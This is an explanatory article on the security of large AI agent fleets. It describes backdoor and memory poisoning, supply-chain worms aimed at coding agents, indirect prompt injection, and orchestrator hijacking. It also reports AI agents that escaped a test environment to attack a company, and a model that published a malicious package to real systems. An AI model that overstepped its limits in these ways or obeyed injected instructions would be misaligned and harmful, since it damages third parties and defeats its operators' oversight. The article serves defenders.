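# Security of large fleets of autonomous AI agents: tampering, takeover, cascading failure and failover

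## What an agent fleet is and how its parts depend on one another

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over many steps, with little human direction. A fleet is many deployed agents that share components, computing capacity or communication, whether or not they work on a common task. Companies and private users now run agents by the thousand. Fleet security concerns how a problem with one agent, or with something all the agents use, affects the rest of the fleet. An attacker may alter or take over many agents at once, and a fault may also spread from agent to agent without an attacker. When operators move work to the surviving agents or to a backup, they may stop the failure or spread it further.

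On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on agentic AI with the US National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), it was the first cybersecurity guidance from those five countries specifically on the subject.

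### Agents, swarms, orchestrators and control planes

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) describes an agent as a large language model (LLM) plus software scaffolding: tools, communication protocols, and memory that retains context. Because the model decides each step as it goes, an agent can handle more varied situations than ordinary automation, but its operator has more difficulty predicting what it will do.

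Agents that exchange information and divide work among themselves form a swarm, which needs no leader. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CBS News in *What is an "AI swarm"* that such agents leave notes for one another and change approach when they meet an obstacle. Other fleets have an orchestrator, an agent or program that assigns work to other agents and collects their results. Commercial products now include orchestrators. Every's *Inside Anthropic's 2026 Developer Conference* lists, among new features of Anthropic's hosted agent service, a coordinator agent that starts subagents in parallel.

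The control plane, a level above the orchestrator, consists of the systems that configure, update, authorise, start and stop agents. It controls whether an agent runs, on what model and with which permissions, while the orchestrator assigns the tasks. Microsoft's *Stay in control as agents become part of everyday work* presents the product Agent 365 as a control plane. Agent 365 combines a registry of the fleet, a map of agents' activity and connections, and access control. In May 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced a preview of registry synchronisation, so that security teams could also see agents built on Amazon's and Google's platforms. This is convenient for defenders, but it also puts more of the fleet under one set of administrators' accounts.

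### How large fleets have become

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, shows how fast fleets grow and how hard they are to count. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* tracked its growth from about 1,000 instances to over 21,000 in under a week in late January 2026. By 9 February, the security rating firm SecurityScorecard was warning of instances open to takeover (SiliconANGLE, *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits*, 2026). The firm counted 40,214 exposed instances, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports over 40,000 active instances, based on the OpenClaw project's own telemetry in April.

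Those two figures of about 40,000 measure different things, since an instance can be active without being exposed to the internet. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, cites live checks from late March that found roughly 500,000 instances facing the internet. That is far more than either figure, including the telemetry count of active instances from a few weeks later. A cautious estimate is tens of thousands of instances, though there could be hundreds of thousands. By the definition above, OpenClaw agents form a fleet even when each has a different owner, because they run the same code, draw on the same skill marketplace and meet in the same channels, though most people who own a single agent would not say they belong to one.

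The numbers inside companies are similar. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published figures for its own research and engineering. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the figure as "over 30,000". An undated Microsoft page mentions more than 100,000 agents on the company's own tenant (its section of the Microsoft cloud), but that counts all existing agents, which may not all run at once. One person may direct a large share of such a fleet. Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, put his own count at "maybe a few hundred" one morning in June and at thousands or tens of thousands on other days, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code, says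 there are days he manages tens of thousands of AI agents at once* (2026).

These are technology companies describing themselves, and they are not typical. According to Inc. Russia, only about 15% of the 501 executives Deloitte surveyed reported large-scale, coordinated use of several agents, and another 42% were still testing a small number.

### A fleet that pays invoices

In a hypothetical company, 1,000 agents check and pay invoices. They work in 20 groups of 50, and each group gets its tasks from its own orchestrator, which is not counted among the 1,000. All the agents use the same main model provider and the same backup provider. They read incoming invoices through one shared document scanner and install skills (reusable packages of instructions and code) from one repository.

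Each agent normally carries 1 unit of work and can carry 1.25. The fraction by which capacity exceeds normal load is the spare capacity, written α:

α = (1.25 − 1) / 1 = 0.25

The whole fleet therefore carries 1,000 units on an ordinary day and could carry 1,250.

### What the agents share

The model is the most widely shared part. If the main provider goes down, all 1,000 agents lose their model. A flaw in the model would also affect all of them, with less warning. Reid and colleagues call it monoculture collapse when agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. For example, an invoice worded so that it misleads one agent will probably mislead many others.

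A contract with the backup provider helps only if the agents can do their job on its model. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a production system within the past year. Of those, 70% needed a few weeks or more of additional engineering, and only 13% found the swap close to a configuration change. The survey asked about replacements in general, and in an emergency an operator might accept worse results for a day.

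Changes to configuration or memory have a narrower reach but last longer. An OpenClaw agent loads a set of plain-text files into the model's instructions at the start of every session. Zhang and colleagues found that the framework does not check whether anyone has altered these files, so a change survives a restart. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026) adds that scheduled runs can trigger the altered instructions again with nobody present. How many agents a change affects depends on where the file is stored. For example, a planted note that a supplier has moved its bank account endangers the invoices one agent handles if it is in that agent's private memory, but every invoice from that supplier if it is in a template the company uses to set up all its agents.

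When agents share a skill or tool, any improvement or defect in it can affect all of them. The email security company Abnormal AI runs its agents on a common platform with a shared catalogue of tools and guidance. Its article *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness* lists as an advantage that improving one item helps every agent that uses it. A mistake in an item would spread the same way. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) cites a finding by Cisco that 26% of about 31,000 publicly available skills had at least one vulnerability, meaning a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not it was put there on purpose. The invoice fleet's scanner is also a tool, and if it misreads a digit in an account number, an agent can check the invoice carefully and still pay the wrong account.

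If an agent's credential (a password, key or token that lets it act) is compromised, the damage extends to whatever that credential opens, however narrow the agent's task. OpenClaw typically runs with the same privileges as the machine's owner, according to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026). Where the machine permits administrator commands without a password, an attacker who controls the agent's session can change user passwords and keep control of the host. If 50 invoice agents share one payment key, an attacker who obtains it can make any payment those agents can make, and revoking the key stops all 50 from paying.

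Agents can influence one another directly through messages. A language model reads its instructions, its owner's requests and a stranger's post as one stream of text, and Zhang and colleagues note that OpenClaw agents routinely act on what their peers write without distinguishing it from their owner's orders. One false message can therefore affect every agent that reads the channel, and a worm uses this to copy itself from one agent to the next.

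Shared computing capacity connects agents that have nothing else in common. At Abnormal AI the bottleneck is inference, or running the model itself, and adding workers does not help once the company reaches its provider's rate limit. One agent stuck in a loop could use up an allowance that many others depend on, without sending any of them a message. The company saves capacity by investigating each email once and using the result for every recipient's request, which avoided about 1.04 million repeat investigations between 30 August and 28 October 2026. But those requests now depend on a single investigation, so a wrong verdict goes to every recipient.

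Monitoring can also become a shared component. Mint reports that all actions of Anthropic's agents pass through an online monitor before execution. If such a monitor fails, its operator has to choose between halting the fleet and letting it act unmonitored.

### Three networks

A diagram of which agents communicate with each other shows only some of these connections. A fleet has at least three networks, and their links can differ.

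In the communication network, a link means that one agent can send another a message. In the invoice fleet, this network consists of 20 stars, each with an orchestrator at the centre and 50 agents around it. The dependency network links each agent to what it cannot work without, and here all 1,000 agents depend on the same provider, scanner and repository. The reassignment network links each agent to those that would take over its work if it failed. This network may have no visible traffic on a normal day, so its links are easy to overlook until a failure activates them.

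The scanner's misread digit reaches agents in both group 1 and group 18, although they never exchange messages. It would still reach both if a security team cut every channel between the groups, which the team might think enough to keep them safe from each other. If group 1 fails and the company sends that group's unpaid invoices to group 18, an invoice that brought down group 1 would reach a healthy group along a path that appears in neither of the other two networks.

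Keeping all reassignment inside a group would close that path, but the group would run out of spare capacity sooner than the whole fleet would, and overload is itself a kind of failure. A group has 12.5 units of spare capacity (50 × 0.25), while the whole fleet has 250.

The deployed network may also differ from the one engineers designed. OpenClaw's designers intended its gateway for traffic within a single machine, but according to *ASTELD*, misconfiguration, cloud hosting and users' choices frequently expose it to the public internet.

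### How components fail, and what the owner loses

Engineers of distributed systems distinguish crash faults, in which a component stops responding, from Byzantine faults, in which it keeps responding but may give wrong, inconsistent or malicious answers. A Byzantine fault can occur without an attacker, for example when a language model misstates an invoice total.

Crashes and wrong answers need different detectors. An orchestrator can detect a crash with a timer. If an agent has not answered within a minute, the orchestrator gives its invoices to another agent. To catch an agent that answers promptly but wrongly, the orchestrator needs an independent second opinion. Three invoice agents that use the same model and the same scanner may well agree on the same wrong account number. Agents that can see one another's answers may also reinforce each other's errors when the operator wanted separate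 judgments, a problem Reid and colleagues call conformity bias.

Security specialists classify the resulting losses as losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality is lost when someone reads data they have no right to read, such as suppliers' bank details. Integrity is lost when data or behaviour changes without authority, as when an attacker replaces an account number. Availability is lost when the service isn't working when people need it, and suppliers go unpaid. A crash fault mainly harms availability, while a Byzantine fault can harm any of the three. Protecting one can mean giving up another. For example, shutting down all 1,000 agents at the first sign of tampering protects the integrity of the payments but makes the payment service unavailable.

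### Where trouble comes from

Outsiders have no legitimate access to the fleet, but they may not need it to mount an attack. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can post in channels that agents read, publish skills and control web pages, but who has no access to any agent's files. Anyone who can send the invoice company an invoice can put text in front of its agents.

Insiders have an advantage over outsiders because an employee who is allowed to edit the control plane can redirect the whole fleet with a change that looks routine. Suppliers (the model providers, the maker of the scanner, the publishers of skills) can do comparable harm if they act maliciously, are hacked, or ship a bad update. These categories overlap because an outsider can quickly become a supplier on OpenClaw's marketplace, which lets any user publish a skill after an automated malware scan.

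The remaining source is agents that exceed their instructions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. CBS News reports that about 1,200 agents were involved, that they sent one another more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The AI safety researcher David Krueger pointed out to CBS News that the developers had removed the usual guardrails for the test, so the case is better evidence of what coordinated agents can do than of how often an ordinary fleet would do it. Anthropic's August figures give some idea of the frequency in normal work. Mint reports that the company's online monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or over 21,000 in the month. This count doesn't measure how many of the blocked decisions would have done harm, because a cautious monitor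 also blocks harmless actions.

In December 2025 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario. The ten risks it lists are goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure inter-agent communication, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. Most of these can affect an agent working alone.

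The entries on inter-agent communication and cascading failures are specific to fleets. In the first, Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe forged messages that misdirect whole clusters of agents. SC Media's *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents* summarises the second as an initial defect amplified into system-wide impact. Symptoms of a cascading failure include spread from one customer's systems to another's and feedback loops that repeat an unsafe action. Rogue agents may behave deceptively while each of their actions looks legitimate on its own. Sotiropoulos and colleagues attach a named incident or exploit to six of the ten entries, including rogue agents, but not to inter-agent communication or cascading failures.

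## Tampering with the components a fleet shares

Tampering is an unauthorised change to an agent's model weights, memory, skills, software or configuration. An attacker who tampers with a shared component can reach many agents with one change, because the agents load it during their ordinary work. The damage depends on who can write to the component, when agents load it and how many load the same copy. The table applies these factors to the invoice fleet of 1,000 agents.

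| Component | Who can write to it | When agents load it | Agents one change reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The provider and, indirectly, anyone whose text enters the training data | The provider's servers load them at start-up, and agents use them at every call | All 1,000 |
| Long-term memory | The agent itself, often after reading text from outsiders | At the start of a session, or when the agent looks something up | 1 if the memory is private, 50 if one group shares it |
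| Skills and tool descriptions | Their publishers | When the agent chooses or uses a tool | Every agent that has the skill or tool, up to 1,000 |
| Software packages | Their maintainers, and the automated systems that publish for them | At installation or update, then whenever the program runs | Up to 1,000 |
| Configuration files | Administrators, and any program that runs under the agent's account | At the start of a session | 1 for a local file, 1,000 for a company template |

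All five kinds of change survive a restart, so restarting an agent that behaves oddly won't undo tampering unless the operator first installs a clean copy.

### Model weights and training data

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine its answers. An attacker with write access to a stored model file can replace it, which mainly concerns companies that run a model on their own machines. Other attackers can publish documents and hope that a developer collects them as training data. In both cases the attacker may want a backdoor, which is behaviour the model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. A backdoored model might check invoices correctly for months and then approve any invoice that contains a certain phrase.

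Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor hardly changed with the size of the model, even though the documents made up a smaller share of a larger model's training data. Doubling the training data therefore does little to hinder an attacker, whereas it would double the attacker's work if a backdoor required poisoning a fixed percentage of the data.

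The experiment does not show how likely such a backdoor is in a deployed fleet. The researchers added the poisoned data to the training set themselves, while an outsider needs the developer to collect it and fail to filter it out. The backdoor then has to survive the further training that turns a raw model into a product. To attack the invoice fleet, the outsider must also get an invoice containing the trigger to the agents, and the model's altered answer must lead to a payment that the agents' permissions allow.

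### Memory, skills and tool descriptions

An agent writes its own long-term memory, so an outsider can corrupt it without access to the file, by getting the agent to read a false statement and note it down. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini, and point out that a poisoned memory can change behaviour long after the conversation that planted it. For example, a false note taken from an invoice may cause a wrong payment months later. If the operator has recorded the source of each note, it can delete everything that came from that invoice. Otherwise it has to check the notes by hand or clear the memory, which also removes anything useful the agents had learned.

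The documents that agents search while they work have a similar weakness. According to SC Media, OWASP warns in its 2026 list of risks for language-model applications that attackers can poison the results of these searches.

Skills combine text with code, which makes them hard to review. A malware scanner may find nothing wrong with the code and miss a plain-English instruction to send a copy of each invoice elsewhere. A malicious skill can also carry a worm, as Zhang and colleagues showed with AgentWorm.

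A model learns what a tool does and when to use it from a short text called the tool description. The model reads this description along with its other instructions, so changing it can affect an agent that never calls the tool. If the tool runs on someone else's server, the server's owner can often change the description without the fleet installing anything. Sotiropoulos and colleagues mention an exploit of GitHub's connection to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking agents to tools. They list incidents but give no rates, so it is hard to say how common tampering with memory or tool descriptions is.

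### Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma

The evidence for tampering with software packages is much better. Developers publish these reusable pieces of code in public registries. Two of the largest are npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Packages usually depend on other packages, so a fleet may well run code written by people its operator has never heard of.

In May 2026 a worm known as Mini Shai-Hulud spread through both registries, starting with TanStack, a set of open-source JavaScript libraries. According to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*, the attacker copied a TanStack repository on 10 May, added malicious code and submitted it the next day as a proposed change. This placed malicious files in a cache that TanStack's automated build system reused. When the real release process ran, it loaded those files, and the attacker's code searched the machine's memory and stole the temporary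 token that identified TanStack to npm. The attacker used this token to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, as InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports from TanStack's own review.

The malicious versions stole credentials from the machines that installed them, and the worm used those credentials to publish more malicious versions. Within 48 hours it had reached 172 packages, with 403 malicious versions between them, according to VentureBeat. Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* lists packages from Mistral AI among those affected. SC Media, summarising a quarterly OWASP review, reports over 518 million downloads of the affected packages. That figure reflects how widely the packages are used, and most of the downloads may not have been of malicious versions.

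TeamPCP, the group behind the worm, released the worm's code in mid-May, and a variant called Miasma appeared about two weeks later. Microsoft (2026) counted 32 affected packages from Red Hat, a business software company, in more than 90 versions. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the compromise to a GitHub account that had itself been compromised. The security firm Tenable says the stolen credential had been in criminals' logs for seven weeks before anyone used it. On 3 June Miasma hit another 57 npm packages, in at least 286 versions.

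Totals for the two worms vary by source and date. Tenable counted at least 89 packages for Miasma from 1 to 5 June, which matches 32 plus 57. The security firm Socket's tracker of the campaign later listed 143 across both registries. The blog Hive Security describes a further Mini Shai-Hulud wave on 19 May with 323 packages, more than Socket's total, so the two are evidently not counting the same thing. None of these package counts measures how many agents ran the malicious code.

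The part of the campaign aimed most directly at agents didn't need a package. Coding assistants read configuration files from the project folder they work in, so anyone who can write to a project can influence the assistant of everyone who opens it. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes a change that Miasma made to five repositories within 49 seconds on 3 June. The change touched six files, one containing the malicious program and five that made developers' tools start it.

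In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the coding assistants of Anthropic and Google, a setting ran the program whenever a session began. In Cursor, another assistant, the model received a written rule that the program was a required part of the project's setup. The code editor VS Code started it when someone opened the folder, with no AI involved, and the last file attached it to the project's test command. A well-trained model might refuse the instruction in Cursor, but that defence would not work in Claude Code or Gemini CLI, because the software around the model ran the command.

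SafeDep found 123 repositories with the Claude Code and Gemini CLI settings, and regards this as a minimum because GitHub's search doesn't cover every branch. On 5 June GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories. The security firm StepSecurity, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), found that the attacker had used the same contributor's account as in an attack on a Microsoft package in May. Microsoft said only that it had removed some repositories while it investigated, and HaystackID, a company that handles electronic evidence, cautions that the public record doesn't establish that the 73 repositories carried the program aimed at assistants. There is direct evidence for at least two of them, durabletask and llm-fine-tuning, which appear both in SafeDep's search results and on The Hacker News's list of affected repositories.

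These configuration files also make cleaning up harder. Mini Shai-Hulud had already planted some for Claude Code and VS Code, and VentureBeat notes that they stay in the project folder after the owner uninstalls the package. The worm also installed a background program that could erase the user's home directory if the victim revoked the stolen tokens before isolating the machine.

The campaign continued after the first week of June. On 9 June someone published what they claimed was Miasma's full source code, with support for attacking 15 coding agents, according to the risk-monitoring company Dataminr. ThaiCERT's *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code* (2026) reports that on 24 June attackers used one maintainer's account to update over 20 package versions in less than three seconds. No person could review changes at that speed, so a check can stop them only if it runs automatically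 or holds the update back.

### A malicious package that an AI model published

An attacker doesn't always need a maintainer's account to distribute a malicious package. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the model Claude Mythos 5 had to find secret information on a fictional company's network. The company's setup instructions told new developers to install a Python package that didn't exist. The model worked out that the company's machines would install a package published under that name, so it built a malicious one and uploaded it to PyPI.

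Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the model was using the real PyPI. Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation.

The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which installs Python packages to check them for malware. The code took credentials from the scanner, and the model used them to get further into the company's infrastructure. PyPI's security systems then removed the package. A scanner that runs suspicious code should not hold credentials that are useful to an attacker.

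Anthropic doesn't describe the 15 systems as a fleet, and the attack was small compared with the campaigns of May and June. But it required little, because anyone can register an unclaimed package name, and an agent that installs whatever its setup instructions mention will install that person's code.

### Signatures and integrity checks

A signature lets the recipient of a file check that the holder of a certain key signed it and that nobody has changed it since. Many packages now also carry provenance, a signed record of the repository they came from and the automated process that built them. A signature protects well against someone who swaps a file on a download server, but it doesn't prove that the signed file is harmless.

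Valid provenance did not protect users in the TanStack attack, according to SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used provenance standard. It explains that all 84 malicious versions had valid records with the correct repository and release process. The records were accurate because the attacker's code had run inside that process and used its real token. Microsoft likewise found authentic provenance signatures on the Red Hat packages, and Tenable says that Miasma's packages met the standard's highest level.

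Attackers may also steal the keys used to sign software. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the worm reached two employees' devices and took a limited amount of credential material from code repositories that contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. OpenAI found no malicious software signed with these certificates, but it replaced them. It gave Mac users about a month, until 12 June, before revoking the old certificate, because revocation could have blocked new downloads and first launches of genuine apps. A fleet that trusts only one signing key has the same problem. If the operator revokes the key after a theft, the agents can't receive legitimate updates, including the repair, until they have a new key.

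Integrity checks compare a file with a fingerprint (a hash) that the operator recorded. They would catch a new line in an agent's configuration file, a change that OpenClaw's framework doesn't check for. They miss anything that was already malicious when the operator took the fingerprint, such as a model with a backdoor from its training data. They are also of little use for an agent's memory, because it is supposed to change.

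Some scanners instead look for the fingerprints of known malware. According to SafeDep, Miasma's developers changed the encryption of their launcher between waves, so that its fingerprint changed but its function did not.

A defence can also block a way of running malicious code, whoever signed the code. Red Hat uses the 32 affected packages in its cloud console, and it removes installation scripts from packages before deploying them there. This is a sensible precaution, but attackers can look for another trigger. In the wave of 3 June, they hid the trigger in a build file that npm processes automatically, which got past scanners that inspect only installation scripts.

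### Waiting and staged updates

An operator can also delay installing new versions so that others have time to find problems. According to Rescana, an outside researcher noticed the malicious TanStack versions within 20 to 26 minutes, and npm removed them the same evening. A fleet that installed only versions at least a day old would have avoided them, and Anthropic's package as well. OpenAI was introducing a minimum age for packages when the attack happened, but its two affected devices had not yet received the setting, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download.

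A minimum age also delays urgent security fixes, and it doesn't apply to files that an agent copies straight from a repository. Checking the dates of changes there wouldn't have been reliable either. SafeDep found that the attacker had backdated the change to Microsoft's durabletask to 2020.

In a staged update, the operator first gives the new version to a small part of the fleet and watches what happens. Suppose that a tampered update goes to 20 of the 1,000 invoice agents, and that each affected agent has a 5% probability of revealing itself during the trial, for instance by contacting an unknown server. If the agents reveal themselves independently, the probability of detecting the tampering is

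P = 1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

where p is the probability for one agent and n is the number of agents in the trial. There is thus a 36% chance that the trial looks clean and the operator sends the update to the other 980 agents. For a 95% chance of detection, n has to be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4, so the trial needs 59 agents.

The operator doesn't know p, but a clean trial with 20 agents gives a rough upper limit. If p were above about 14%, the operator would have had a better than 95% chance of noticing something. Any lower value remains quite possible.

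Running the trial for longer can make up for a small number of agents. If each agent has a 5% chance of revealing the change on any one day, independent of other days, 20 agents over three days give 60 chances and a detection probability of about 95%. The agents also need to differ from one another. If all 20 come from one group and see the same kinds of invoices, either all or none of them may reveal the change, and in the extreme case the probability of detection falls back to 5%. Taking one agent from each of the 20 groups would be better.

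A trial of any size will miss a change that waits for a later trigger. If the tampered software does nothing unusual until next month, p is zero during the trial, so the chance of detection, 1 − 1^n, is zero even when all 1,000 agents take part. Some malware already checks its surroundings before acting. Microsoft found that Miasma stopped on computers with certain regional settings and could limit itself to automated build systems, so a trial on the wrong machines would not have revealed it.

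Staging also covers only changes that pass through the operator's update system. A note that an agent writes into its own memory, or a tool description that changes on a supplier's server, reaches the agents without a trial. The loss then depends on what those agents have permission to do. For example, an agent that can pay only accounts a person has already approved is much less useful to an attacker, even if its software has been tampered with.

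## Taking over agents through credentials and control points

Takeover means gaining the power to direct an agent's actions. An attacker can do this by changing the agent's configuration or skills, or without changing any component, by giving the agent orders or using its credentials to act in its name. The attacker may steal a credential, find an exposed endpoint (a network address where an agent or model accepts requests from anyone), compromise an orchestrator or the control plane, or hide instructions in something the agent reads. In the invoice fleet, these attacks could affect anywhere from one agent to all 1,000.

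| What the attacker obtains | Reach | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| One worker's own credential | 1 agent | Make any payment that agent may make |
| A payment key that a group shares | The payments of 50 agents | Pay without involving any agent |
| A worker's exposed endpoint | 1 agent | Give it tasks, which it does with its own permissions |
| An orchestrator | 50 agents | Assign false tasks and suppress the results |
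| An administrator's account on the control plane | 1,000 agents | Redirect, stop or replace agents and widen their permissions |
| Instructions hidden in an invoice | 1 agent, or 50 if they reach the orchestrator | Whatever the agents have authority to do and can be talked into |

An attacker who impersonates an agent calls for a different response from one who gives agents commands. Someone who has copied the group's payment key can keep using it until the operator revokes it, even if all 50 agents are shut down. If an attacker controls the orchestrator, the workers' logs may look normal because each worker followed the orchestrator's instructions.

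### Moltbook's database

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post, comment and send each other private messages. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how the company got into the site's whole database within minutes. The code that every visitor's browser downloaded contained a database key. This is normal with the database service Moltbook used, because access rules in the database are supposed to limit what people can do with the key. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone could read and change everything in the database without logging in.

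The database held 1.5 million tokens, each giving full control of one agent's account. It also held 4,060 private conversations. In some of these, agents had sent each other keys to OpenAI's service, so the leak also exposed accounts outside Moltbook. A Moltbook token let its holder post and send messages as the agent, but did not by itself give access to the computer the agent ran on.

Write access was arguably worse, because an attacker could have put hidden instructions into posts that thousands of agents read. Wiz confirmed the write access by editing an existing post, but this test does not show that any attacker had used it.

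Wiz first contacted the site's maintainer at 21:48 UTC on 31 January 2026. A fix at 23:29 secured the table that held the tokens, but strangers could still rewrite posts until 00:44 the next day. The last fix came at 01:00.

About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million Moltbook accounts, an average of 88 each, and anyone could register more with a simple program. Moltbook also had no way to check whether an account belonged to an AI. The number of working agents an attacker could have influenced is therefore unknown.

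### Exposed models and Symantec's decoy

An attacker doesn't need stolen credentials to use an exposed endpoint. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, requires no password by default. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) reports that early in 2026 the security firms SentinelLabs and Censys found 175,000 Ollama servers open to the internet in 130 countries. About half of them could carry out actions as well as produce text.

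LLMjacking is the unauthorized use of someone else's model. The owner pays for the computing, while the attacker stays anonymous and has no account that a provider could ban. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a marketplace that resold access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40 to 60%. If the model isn't connected to any agents, the owner loses money and capacity but not control of a fleet. An open Model Context Protocol server is more dangerous because it may connect to files, databases and a command line.

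Whoever runs a model endpoint can also influence the agents that rely on it. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* relays a case in which someone offered a researcher's decoy server as a free model service. A real coding agent connected and sent its session history, the contents of its working folders and a list of its tools. The decoy did not make the agent run anything, but a malicious server could have tried. If an attacker changed the provider's address in the template that all 1,000 invoice agents load, the attacker's server would supply the decisions for the whole fleet.

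Symantec, a security company, has described an attack tool designed to recruit exposed models one after another. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* dates Symantec's report to 21 October 2026. Symantec had set up a honeypot, a decoy posing as an unprotected AI service. The attackers mistook it for a working model in the summer and sent it their complete instructions, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026).

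These defined about 74 tools for scanning the internet, breaking into web applications, copying databases and controlling a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one party's command). The hijacked model was to plan the attack and choose the tools, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Part of the text presented credential theft as ordinary programming work so that a commercial model would cooperate. In a mode the operators named "Skynet", the model was to keep finding targets, infecting them and installing cryptocurrency-mining software. Some tools looked for more leaked keys and open endpoints, which could be used for further break-ins.

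Symantec observed a set of instructions and, a day later, a request from a different address that contained a script for installing mining software. The honeypot ran neither. It logged over 127,000 requests in total, from tens of thousands of addresses, but most were scans for open models, attempts to use stolen keys and searches for configuration files.

TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec doesn't say how many attackers or victims there were. TechRadar's summary still says that the agent stole credentials and deployed miners, which is more than the honeypot could establish.

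Other decoys have caught people using the same method. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs recorded three operators using its exposed endpoints to run offensive tools, and Infobae reports that one was targeting a live French auction site. In October and November, Amazon's decoys attracted agents that preferred AI gateways, programs that hold a company's keys for several model providers. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* says Amazon could not verify every outcome in the records it captured. For the invoice company, a gateway that holds the keys to both its main and backup providers would be particularly bad to lose.

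### The confused deputy

An attacker with no credentials may still be able to induce an agent to use its own on the attacker's behalf. A component whose legitimate authority is misused this way is called a confused deputy. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler that had permission to write to the directory containing a system's billing records. A user without that permission asked the compiler to save output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records. The compiler was running with both its own permissions and the user's, and had no way to distinguish which it was using.

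Agents have a similar weakness, since their models don't reliably separate instructions from data. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads as part of its job. For example, the attacker might add an instruction to an invoice to pay a different account from now on. If the agent complies, the bank receives a valid request from an agent that is allowed to pay.

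An operator could split the job so that no agent both reads invoices and can make payments. This gives only limited protection if the paying agent acts on the reading agent's reports, because an outsider's text can arrive inside a report and so come from a trusted sender. At each handover, the system may lose track of where a request originated. Delegation therefore increases the risk, because an outsider can potentially use the permissions of every component that acts on the text, directly or through others.

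Attackers can also try repeatedly. Suppose that hidden instructions have a 2% chance of taking over a worker, and that a worker under the attacker's control has a 10% chance of misleading its orchestrator. One malicious invoice then has a probability of 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002 of reaching all 50 agents in the group. If the attacker sends 500 such invoices and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

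P = 1 − (1 − 0.002)^500 ≈ 0.63

The operator might notice the failed attempts first, if anyone looks for them.

### Hijacking the orchestrator

The calculation assumes that an attacker must compromise the worker before the orchestrator, but *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman et al., 2025) shows that this isn't necessary. The researchers built systems of cooperating agents with published frameworks and exposed them to malicious web pages and local files during ordinary user tasks. Their attack targets the information that agents exchange to coordinate their work, rather than the reasoning of one agent. The agent that opens the page only has to report what it found. The orchestrator then treats the attacker's text as part of the system's own coordination and assigns the next step based on it, for instance to an agent that can run code.

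When the agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o, attacks from web pages got the system to run malicious code in 58 to 90% of attempts, depending on the orchestrator. The method worked even where earlier attacks had failed against the same models and frameworks. A fleet can therefore be vulnerable even if each worker resists injection when tested separately. In the invoice example, if workers always pass the text on, the attack's chance of success per invoice rises from 0.2% to 10%, and 22 invoices give it a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

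GPT-4o is several generations old, so these rates are out of date. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites tests in which indirect prompt injection still succeeded against models of the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 3 generations, but we can't infer from this how often an orchestrator built on such models would pass control to an attacker.

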